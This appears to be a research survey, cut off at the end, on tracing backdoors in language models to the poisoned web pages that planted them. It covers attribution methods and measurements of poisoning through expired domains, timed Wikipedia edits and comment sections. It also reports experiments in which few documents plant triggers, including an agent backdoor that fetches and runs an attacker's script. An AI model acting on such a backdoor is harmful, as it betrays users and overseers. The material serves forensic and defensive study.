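# Tracing a backdoor in a released AI model to the web sources that planted it

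## What tracing a backdoor to its source involves

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. Developers train these models largely on text from the web, so someone who controls a few web pages may be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers. If the behaviour is discovered only after release, the developer starts with a strange output and tries to trace it back to the training documents that caused it, then to the web addresses those documents came from, and finally to the people who put the pages there.

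### How scraped text becomes a model

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge collection of documents, the corpus, through the model in batches, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the tokens that came next a little more probable. Every document can change every weight slightly, but by default the finished weights contain no link back to the documents that changed them, as Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of research on where training data comes from.

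The Allen Institute for AI has published an unusually full account of training in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). It describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on another 50 or 100 billion to teach the model to handle long documents. Fine-tuning follows, on much smaller, purpose-built datasets. The model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Most of the pretraining text comes from the web. *SwaFlow* (2026), which used the same pretraining mix for other models, reports that about 76% of the mix by weight is from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages.

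Web pages are processed before they enter the training mix. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates, filtered for quality, and repeated the highest-ranked web text up to seven times. Their later training data also includes synthetic question sets built from Reddit and Wikipedia material. This processing affects tracing because a rewritten passage has only the web address of its parent text, and when several sites carry the same text, deduplication may keep the copy from a site the attacker never altered.

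### Backdoors, triggers and poison documents

A backdoor's trigger is the input pattern that switches it on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that, given an input x, draws its output y from a target distribution p_t(y | x) when x contains the trigger T, and from its baseline distribution p_b(y | x) otherwise. Unlike ordinary malware, a backdoor is not a malicious program hidden in the model file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the model as having learned a conditional instruction to do a particular thing when it sees a particular phrase.

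*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures backdoors with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of prompts containing the trigger that bring out the planted behaviour, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary prompts that the model still answers correctly. A working backdoor has a success rate near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy unchanged, at about 0.88 in Khilar's small models, so a developer who tests only with ordinary prompts sees no sign of it.

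From here on, this report uses an invented example. An attacker puts 100 pages on a hobby gardening site. Each page has sensible advice about roses, then the phrase "copper teapot Thursday", then a recipe for leek soup. These pages are poison documents, meaning training documents that an attacker wrote or altered to plant a behaviour. A crawler fetches them in March, and the developer trains a model on the crawl and releases it in the autumn. By then the site has a new owner and sells bicycle parts. A user who happens to paste the phrase into a question about tax gets a recipe for leek soup.

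The example is harmless but plausible. *Gaperon* (2025), the report on a set of French-English models, describes an equally harmless backdoor planted for research. Three Latin words switch the model from English into French, and another three switch it into German. For each phrase, there were 25,600 poison documents, made of natural English text that changed language after the trigger. Each document appeared once among the trillions of tokens used in training. On 1,000 new documents, the triggers worked about 90% of the time in the smallest model and 99% in the largest.

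### From an output to a person

Tracing the soup recipe to the person who wrote the gardening pages involves three separate tasks, each requiring a different kind of evidence.

Attribution connects the output to training documents. It requires the model, the text it trained on, and a method for estimating which documents made the output more likely. Such methods are called training data attribution. If the developer knows the exact phrase and the phrase is rare, an ordinary text search of the corpus will quickly find candidates. But the search can match documents that contributed nothing, such as a forum post that quotes the phrase in passing, and it will miss poison documents that word the phrase slightly differently.

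A provenance record connects a document to an address and a fetch time. Attribution cannot supply either, because it works on text and gradients, and a passage about roses looks the same whichever site it came from. The time matters as much as the address because, as Hohensinner and colleagues note, sources are edited and earlier versions may become inaccessible. An address without a date leads only to the current site, which in the example belongs to a bicycle shop. Ideally the record also holds a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. An investigator can use it to check whether an archived copy matches the file the crawler fetched.

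Establishing control means finding out who could change the content at that address at that time. The corpus doesn't contain this information. The evidence is in domain registrations, hosting accounts, edit histories and web archives. Even a correct address can lead to the wrong person, because domains expire and pass to new owners, and on a wiki or a forum the owner of the site did not write the page.

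Errors also carry forward. If attribution picks out an innocent page, accurate provenance and registration records will lead the developer to its innocent owner. Losses at each step compound. Suppose, using made-up rates, that attribution finds 90% of the poison documents, the records hold an address and a time for 80% of those, and the evidence on control is decisive for half of what remains. The developer then reaches the right person for 36 of the 100 pages (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36). One page would be enough in the example, since all 100 sat on the same site, but it would not be enough if the poison were scattered over many sites run by several people.

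### The traceback problem

In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) gave the attribution step its standard form, which they called the "poison traceback problem". They borrowed the idea from digital forensics, where investigators start from a successful attack and reason back to its cause. They worked with image classifiers and malware detectors, so the observed failure is one misclassified input and the wrong label the model gave it. For a language model, the counterpart is one prompt and one bad reply.

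In this set-up, the investigator is the model's owner or a trusted third party. They have the model's weights and architecture, the training pipeline, all the training data, and the exact input and output of the failure. They do not know how the attack worked, how much poison it used, or whether other attacks exist. The attacker can alter any training data under their control, up to half of the whole set, and may know that the investigator will use a traceback tool. The investigator's task is to identify the subset of training data responsible for this one failure, which does not include finding unrelated backdoors in the same model.

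Shan and colleagues use a testable, counterfactual definition of "responsible". A group of training examples is not responsible for a mistake if a model trained without the group would make the same mistake at least as confidently. They judge groups because poisoned examples work together. If one of the 100 gardening pages were removed, the other 99 would probably still teach the model about soup, so testing one page at a time would not identify any of them as responsible. Testing every possible group is also impractical, because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of documents.

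Investigators need provenance logs to trace flagged training examples to their source. The logs may lead to a supplier of bad data, which can be dropped, or to a weak point in the pipeline where somebody inserted the poison, such as a breached server, which can be secured. Shan and colleagues assume the logs are available. Their tool identifies only the poisoned training examples, and it did very well on poison they had planted themselves. They leave open how to make the metadata in the logs accurate and resistant to tampering.

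Shan and colleagues also warn that traceback can lead to the naming of a responsible party, so a false positive can become a false accusation. For that reason they put high precision first among their requirements. They also want high recall, because when several parties have supplied the poison together, a tool that finds only part of it may miss some of them. An attacker might even craft a failure so that traceback points at an innocent data provider, a "false flag". Shan and colleagues therefore want both an effective provenance tool and a human check before anyone acts on a result. An investigator must also first rule out ordinary error, because models make mistakes even when they haven't been poisoned.

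### Measuring whether a method finds the poison

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poison. Recall is the share of poison documents that the method flags. Suppose the developer in the example runs an attribution method over 10,000 documents, including all 100 poison pages. The method flags 80 documents, and 60 of those are poison. It has wrongly flagged 20 documents and missed 40 poison pages, so its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%.

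Precision is much harder to maintain in a larger corpus. With a 1% false positive rate, a method wrongly flags 99 innocent documents in this small collection. In a corpus of ten million documents with the same 100 poison pages, it wrongly flags about 100,000, so even if it also catches every poison page, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. Precision measured on a small test set is therefore a poor guide to precision on a web-scale corpus unless one knows how rare the poison is in each.

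Many attribution methods rank training examples instead of flagging them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem for language models as taking a prompt and its undesirable output and returning a list of training examples, with the most influential first. The investigator then chooses where to cut the list. A shorter list usually gives higher precision but lower recall.

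The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes the ranking across all possible cutoffs. A common way to compute it is to take the precision at each poison page's position in the list and average those values. A perfect ranking scores 1. If the method ranks 60 of the 100 poison pages in the top 60 places and the other 40 at the very bottom, the score is about 0.60. If it ranks 100 clean pages first and all 100 poison pages right after them, the score is about 0.31, even though a reader who checked the first 200 entries would find every poison page. A random ranking scores roughly the share of poison in the data, which is 0.01 here.

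The share of poison in the data is the figure to check before reading any result, because it determines the score expected from chance. In a backdoor test by Li and colleagues, poison made up 5% of the data, and six established methods scored between 0.04 and 0.05 on the model Llama 3 8B, no better than chance. If only one document in ten thousand had been poison, a score of 0.05 would have been far better than chance.

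All of these measures require knowing in advance which documents are poison. Real corpora have no such labels, as Li and colleagues observe, so researchers mix known poison into clean data and test on that. A developer investigating a real incident cannot calculate the precision of the list a method returns, and has to rely on the method's results in tests that may not resemble the incident.

### Who is in a position to investigate

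The investigator that Shan and colleagues imagine is in effect the developer. If the developer has kept its materials, it has the corpus, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. It can also try the trigger on each checkpoint in turn to see when the behaviour first appears. If the logs record the order of the training data, this test narrows the search, though less so when the poison is spread over the whole run, as it was in *Gaperon*.

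Someone who downloads the released weights has far less to work with than the developer. According to *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), such releases often omit the exact data mixture, the training order, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the published documentation of 41 model releases. Of the 27 that offered weights but little else, five adequately explained how the developer had acquired the data and one met the criterion on public datasets. None of the 27 gave enough information to reproduce the data, while all 14 releases in the more open group did. These scores cover only published documentation, and a developer that publishes nothing may have excellent internal records or none. With a fully open model such as Olmo 3, an outsider with enough computing power can investigate a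 backdoor almost as well as the developer can.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built looks for backdoors using only the model files. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poison examples they were trained on. Given the bare markers that normally come before a user's message, such models often reproduce those examples, trigger included. The scanner collects the recurring strings and tests which of them disturb the model's attention patterns and outputs in the way a trigger does. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Those backdoors came from fine-tuning, however. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the scanner on 18 models whose bad behaviour depended on the kind of task, with no trigger phrase, and it flagged none. Even when the scanner succeeds completely, it recovers only a trigger and some fragments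 of poison text, without a web address or a date. A customer who can only send prompts and receive replies through an API cannot see attention patterns, so they cannot run the scanner as designed and can do little more than report the bad output.

### The trigger as a starting point

Most studies assume that the investigator already has information about the backdoor that would be hard to get without luck. Shan and colleagues give their investigator the exact input that caused the failure. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), on deleting backdoors from a model, explicitly assumes a known trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that many methods that only try to detect a backdoor need labelled examples of it or prior knowledge of what the attacker wanted.

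Blind guessing will not find the trigger. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 119 trillion three-token sequences. Khilar's method instead compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the trusted model it came from. It correctly identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, but an attacker who trained against the method defeated it without weakening the backdoor.

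A recorded failure also doesn't always contain the exact phrase that the attacker planted. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered or partial triggers often work. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. The user with the tax question might have typed "copper teapot Tuesday" and still got the recipe, but a developer who searched the corpus for that phrase would find none of the 100 pages.

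## Web measurements: how outsiders can change what is scraped

To plant a backdoor, an attacker first has to get poison documents into the training data. Most research on poisoning assumed this was possible until Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how much of ten popular datasets a stranger with little money could change. They revised the paper in 2024, but the measurements date from 2022 and 2023, and some of what they measured has since changed.

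### Lists of addresses and snapshots

Publishers release web datasets in two forms. Some publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each, and leave users to download the content. LAION-5B, for example, lists about five billion images, which total several hundred terabytes and would raise copyright and privacy problems if republished. Other publishers release a snapshot, which is a fixed copy of the content. Wikipedia and Common Crawl release snapshots at regular intervals.

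The makers of a list fix the addresses but do not control what those addresses serve later. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes the content after the makers have looked at it and before somebody else downloads it. If the gardening site in the example had been on such a list in March, anyone using the list in the autumn would have received pages about bicycle parts. The new owner could have served poisoned content instead. The attack remains possible for as long as people download from the list, which can be many years.

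Every user of a snapshot gets the same copy, so an attacker has to change a page before the snapshot is taken. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page shortly before a scheduled snapshot. A moderator may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it. The attacker may therefore need only a few minutes of access to a page that anyone can edit, whereas split-view poisoning requires lasting control of an address.

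All the lists in the study point to images, so its split-view results mainly apply to models trained on images and captions. Language models get most of their text from snapshots.

### Expired domains

A domain name eventually goes back on sale if its holder stops paying the registrar, the company that leases it out. Criminals were already buying expired domains to spread malware through old links. Carlini and colleagues asked how many images in training datasets were hosted on expired domains.

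The researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in each dataset, in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They then checked whether a registrar was offering the name for sale, and left out names that speculators already held. The revised paper adds three datasets from 2023.

| Dataset | Released | Images listed (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 (at least) |
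|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
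| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |

Older lists have mostly decayed further, but COYO-700M is an exception. On the day it came out, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Its makers took nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains they collected first had lapsed before they published it.

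At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset for less than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 40,000 images, and earlier poisoning experiments had often succeeded with that share or less.

Controlling an expired domain matters only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the original ten datasets and logged requests to them for twelve months, starting in August 2022. The domains served no content, so every image request got a "not found" error. About 15 million requests came in each month, some from crawlers and visitors with no interest in the datasets. The researchers counted an IP address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the monitored images, covering all six domains, and at least half of its requests were for that dataset. For CC-3M, this rule reduced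 the count from 2,401 IP addresses a month to 64.

By this count, an attacker could have poisoned over 800 downloads. The paper reports that total for six months but says elsewhere that the logging ran for twelve, so the monthly rate is uncertain. The rule also misses downloads spread over several machines.

Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked these checks. Six of the datasets now include hashes of their images, which protect users who check them.

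An attacker who buys a domain can change the picture but not the caption, which is fixed in the list. That might have made the attack useless, so Carlini and colleagues tested it on their own copy of LAION-400M. For each of ten object names, such as "apple", they took 1,000 pictures with that word in the caption, all on domains for sale, and replaced them with a single unrelated picture. They then trained a model to match pictures with captions, and it gave the unrelated picture the false name for six of the ten objects. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter reject ten harmless pictures as obscene, and this worked for about 90% of them. Each target required changing only 0.00025% of the dataset.

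These results are serious for image models, but they concern errors on particular pictures and have no direct bearing on trigger phrases that work in any prompt to a language model. A search for past attacks on two of the datasets found none.

### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and offers snapshots, called dumps, for download. In 2022, a dump of the English edition began on the 1st and the 20th of each month, took nearly a day, and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when the dump would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour.

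They used the public record of edits between January 2021 and June 2022 to estimate what an attacker could have done, without making any edits themselves. They identified reversions from editors' comments and measured how long the reverted edits had stood. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour.

A malicious edit ends up in the dump only if it is made before the dump copies the article and survives until then. The exact time of copying is unknown, so the study uses a range of possible times. An edit counts as in time only if it is made before the earliest time the article could be copied, and it has to survive until the latest. The estimate is the average of e × (1 − r) over all articles, where e is 1 for an edit made in time and 0 for one made too late, and r is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the article is copied. This gives an estimate of 6.5% of English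 articles.

The 6.5% figure is conservative about timing, but it leaves out Wikipedia's other protections. Anyone who tried to edit millions of articles in a day would run into rate limits and IP address bans. The calculation also uses the best timing as judged in hindsight. But it counts only one attempt per article, and a determined attacker could try again. It makes more sense to read the figure as a rough chance that a single edit gets through than as the share of Wikipedia that someone could poison in practice.

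Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 editions were easier to poison than the English one. Smaller editions change less between dumps, so the timing of each dump is easier to predict. Some of the lowest figures partly reflect the method, which gives very loose bounds where edits are rare. Carlini and colleagues also expect rate limits and bans to keep real attacks on these editions far below the highest figures. But datasets for languages other than English often rely more heavily on Wikipedia, so each poisoned article has more influence.

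### Random order and delayed release

If the dump copied articles in random order, an attacker couldn't predict when a particular article would be copied and would have to keep the edit in place throughout. Editors took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying randomly over 24 hours would protect roughly 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24).

Carlini and colleagues consider delayed release the more thorough defence. Wikipedia would hold a copy of each article for a while before releasing it, and apply any corrections trusted editors made in the meantime. Extending the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

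Both figures depend on editors noticing the change and on the attacker giving up after the first reversion. Someone with many accounts could keep restoring the edit. An attacker could also pick rarely edited articles, or languages with few moderators, where mistakes last longer. Editors might never revert a subtle change that looks reasonable, in which case no waiting period would help.

Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, changed its dumps in January 2026. According to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its public task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, it stopped the mid-month dumps and began publishing a new set of files beside the old ones. It deprecated the old files of current pages and full page histories but kept the separate file of articles. The entry gives no security reason and does not mention random order or delayed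 release. A staff reply in Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* confirms that files once produced on the 1st and the 20th now come only on the 1st. This gives an attacker half as many opportunities, but the dump date is still public.

The new files may also behave differently from those of 2022. A status note from October 2024 on Wikimedia Phabricator describes a content store that takes in page changes as events, with a periodic job to find missing or mismatched revisions. The old predictions relied on a process that worked through the articles one after another, so the 6.5% estimate may not hold for the new files. It would take a new measurement to tell whether they are easier or harder to poison.

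Government guidance still uses the old numbers. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes both attacks and repeats the $60 and 6.5% figures. It recommends hashes for lists, and random order or a review period for snapshots. It also warns that attackers could poison "as much as" 6.5% of Wikipedia, which presents the figure as a maximum. The study offered it as a cautious estimate that ignored rate limits and bans.

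### Comments on crawled pages

The timing defences are of little use for Common Crawl, which supplies most of the text for many language models. Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody has a trusted original to compare a crawled page with, and no curator is watching for malicious edits. Legitimate pages can also change completely between visits, so a large change is not in itself suspicious. The NSA guidance treats crawled datasets as a separate and greater risk. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until there are better ways to establish trust. Following this advice would prevent nearly everyone from training a language model in the usual way.

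Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured a simpler way to change what is scraped, which is to post in public comment sections. The attacker adds text to somebody else's page and waits for a crawler. The attacker doesn't need an expired domain, and the timing hardly matters.

They estimated the chance of success as the product of three rates. First, they scanned 181,857 pages from a late 2025 Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4% of them. Next, they replaced real comments in their own copies of those pages with short questions and answers, about 37 words long on average, and extracted the text as a developer would. The planted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases. Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus behind Olmo 3. Rules on length, repetition and symbols let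 through 28.8% of the pages, the language filter let through 40.4% of those, and the quality filter let through 47.1% of the pages that were left, so 5.5% passed all the filters. The product is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

So an attempt on a random crawled page has roughly a 0.13% chance of putting a poison document into the corpus. Getting 250 documents in, a common benchmark from poisoning experiments, would take about 190,000 attempts, nearly all of which would fail because the page has no comments. At the same rates, an attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300 attempts.

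Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The first figure is a share of pages before filtering, and the second is a share of documents after it. Filtering removes most pages, so a comparison on the same basis would probably make comments look even more important. Their comparison also assumes that somebody comments on every page that allows it.

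The 3.4% estimate may be too high, because a stored copy of a page doesn't show whether the site blocks bots or holds comments for approval. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites and tested automatic posting only on their own test installations. The filtering figures come from one public pipeline, and a company with its own crawler and filters could get quite different results. The same method ruled out advertisements as a route, because their text loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts and is therefore missing from the static pages that Common Crawl stores.

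Planted text can also stay online for a long time. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined 9,676 Common Crawl pages containing instructions aimed at AI systems that might read them. These instructions act on a model when it reads the page, so unlike backdoors they need no training. Among the pages found in October 2025 that had an older archived copy, 93% already contained such instructions three months earlier and 65% a year earlier. Poison that lasted as long would be present for many successive crawls.

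The owner of a page with poisoned comments, like the owner of a forum, did not write the poison. Finding the person who did would depend on what each site or comment service had logged, possibly across hundreds of sites.

### Poison found in real crawls

Some website owners now serve poisoned content to punish companies that scrape their sites. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the output of these owners' tools into public training data. One tool, Poison Fountain, gives crawlers plausible text and code with deliberate errors. Another, Nepenthes, is a tarpit, which traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. A blogger had also built their own tarpit.

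Zhang and colleagues collected the addresses of such tools from Reddit posts, narrowed 173 candidates to eight, and checked every page that Common Crawl had stored from them. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three of the eight: 495 from the Nepenthes maze, 55 from the blogger's tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The other five contributed nothing, for reasons such as a block on AI crawlers or text that appeared only in a browser. Two further sites, run by the developer of a tarpit called Iocaine, accounted for another 4,353 documents. Zhang and colleagues left these out of their main count because no Reddit post had disclosed the sites.

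A page in Common Crawl still has to pass a developer's filters before it reaches a model. Zhang and colleagues searched more than 443 million documents from FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset built from Common Crawl. The documents came from two crawls that had captured 36 pages of the Nepenthes maze, and the search found one of those pages. They had expected about one, because only 3.0% of the stored maze pages passed when they ran FineWeb's filters themselves.

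Other poison survives filtering much more often. The filters used for the code dataset StarCoder2 passed 93.6% of the code from Poison Fountain and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, even though people who checked a sample of the Poison Fountain code found defects in 66.5% of it. StarCoder2 takes its code from repositories, so somebody would first have to upload the poison to one. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text survived, depending on which of three sets of filters it went through. Zhang and colleagues also tested three published sets of poison, including film reviews with a backdoor trigger. The poisoned and clean versions survived at similar rates, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points.

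In this documented case, poisoned documents from a live website entered a released training corpus. They had no trigger, so this was not a planted backdoor, and nobody trained a model on them to test their effect. The people responsible served the poison from their own sites, so the case provides little evidence about outsiders changing someone else's pages.

An investigator can use crawl records to connect a training document to a particular fetch. The timestamp on the FineWeb page matched the Common Crawl record to the second, which identified both the site and the moment of capture. Zhang and colleagues had to rely on these records because Poison Fountain generates a new response to nearly every request, so comparing the text with the live site would not have worked. Other site owners can also set their servers to forward crawlers to Poison Fountain. The record would then list the site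 that forwarded the request, even though Poison Fountain supplied the text.

### What each attack leaves behind

Split-view poisoning leaves a mismatch between downloads of the same dataset made at different times. An investigator can find the mismatch only if the dataset's makers or an early user kept an earlier copy or its hashes. Comparing these with the developer's version shows which addresses returned different content, and between which dates it changed. The mismatch alone doesn't prove an attack, because websites often resize and replace images.

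Frontrunning leaves a dated edit in Wikipedia's public history. An investigator who finds a poisoned sentence in a dump can look up when somebody added it and which account or internet address they used. If someone reverts the edit, the history normally still shows it, along with the time of the reversion. An edit made minutes before the dump copied the article would be suspicious, though plenty of ordinary vandalism also happens at such times.

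## Poisoning experiments: how few documents plant a backdoor

An attacker who can get pages into a crawl still needs enough of them to change the model. The number needed also matters to an investigator, because it is roughly how many documents a traceback has to find. Researchers measure it by adding known poison documents to training data, training a model on that data and then testing the trigger.

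### A nearly constant number

In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poison. A common rule, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter (weight). A model with 13 billion parameters then needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million poisoned tokens.

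Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poison documents at random through each training set. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

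In this main test, the backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step and is very high for gibberish. They generated text from 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poison documents, the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

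The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but was no harder to poison. In models of all sizes, the backdoor began to work at a similar stage of training, after training on similar numbers of poison documents.

Souly and colleagues tested only three document counts, so the minimum could still change within the range of 100 to 250 as models grow. Any such change is tiny compared with the growth in clean data. If 250 documents were still enough for a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's, they would make up about 0.000007% of it, though this extrapolates well beyond the tested range.

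In a second experiment, the backdoor made the model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from the halfway point with between 0.1% and 5% poison. Success again depended on the number of poison documents the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. Poison documents were less effective when packed into the same batches, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour. This is unlikely to hinder a real attacker, because scraped poison would normally be spread thinly over many batches.

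Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues planted a trigger that made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 did little to change the number of poison examples needed. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poison examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000, for models of both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

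The pattern does not hold for every kind of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a particular person, country or religion. The percentage of poison examples mattered in their tests: 2,000 in a set of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 in 10,000. A general attitude may be easier to dilute than a fixed response to a distinctive phrase, because clean examples also affect a model's attitudes but never contain the phrase.

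Judging by the gibberish test, the 100 gardening pages in the running example would be too few, but producing a soup recipe is a different behaviour and could need more pages or fewer. The developer might also repeat the pages during training, as Ettinger and colleagues did with their highest-ranked web text. That raises the separate question of whether training on one page seven times has the same effect as training on seven different pages.

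### Survival through later training

Souly and colleagues continued training the language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the stages of training that normally follow pretraining.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from pretraining to agents that carry out a user's requests by issuing commands to a computer. The backdoor was designed to make the agent issue a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with poison making up 0.1% of the tokens.

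All later training used clean data and followed Olmo 3's stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, direct preference optimization on pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of trigger. One was a string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to place it somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could appear in a normal request. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, with 32 attempts per prompt. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one attempt contained the malicious command.

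This way of counting suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it gives much higher figures than counting a single attempt. A command with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has a 28% chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.99³²).

Immediately after pretraining, the success rate was low, because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor emerged. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the company-name trigger worked on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimization and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The figures for the rare string were 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5%. Smaller models were less vulnerable at the end of training:

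| Parameters | Company name in a file path | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command, even when the prompt contained a trigger, which shows that the poison caused the behaviour. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts. They also did as well as the clean models on standard benchmarks.

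A poison share of 0.1% amounts to far more than 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried the rare string at a share of 0.0005%, which came to 2,500 documents. At the same average length, 0.1% would be about 500,000. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. Another run with 20 times as much poison reached only 0.8%. Both figures are noisy, since each comes from a single run. The backdoor left a detectable trace at the lower dose, but the experiment does not show that a few hundred documents can plant a reliable one in a finished agent.

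Because the backdoor can survive later training, an investigator who sees only the final model has far more data to search. Clean fine-tuning data does not rule out a poisoned web page, so the whole pretraining corpus remains under suspicion. Checkpoints can also be misleading. A developer who tried the trigger on the saved checkpoints of the 4-billion-parameter model would find that it did little after pretraining and worked well after fine-tuning. They would naturally conclude that someone had poisoned the fine-tuning data, which in this case was clean. Hu and colleagues could rule out that explanation because they had put unpoisoned models through the same stages. A developer with one released model has no such comparison, and an outsider with only the final weights cannot see when the behaviour appeared.

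The company-name trigger creates another difficulty because it worked about as often on prompts with file paths that were not in the poison documents (92.0%) as on prompts with paths that were (92.2%). An investigator who had the exact input that caused the failure could therefore search the corpus for its file path and find nothing. Searching for the company's name alone would find the poison, but also every harmless page that mentions the company.

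### Larger models

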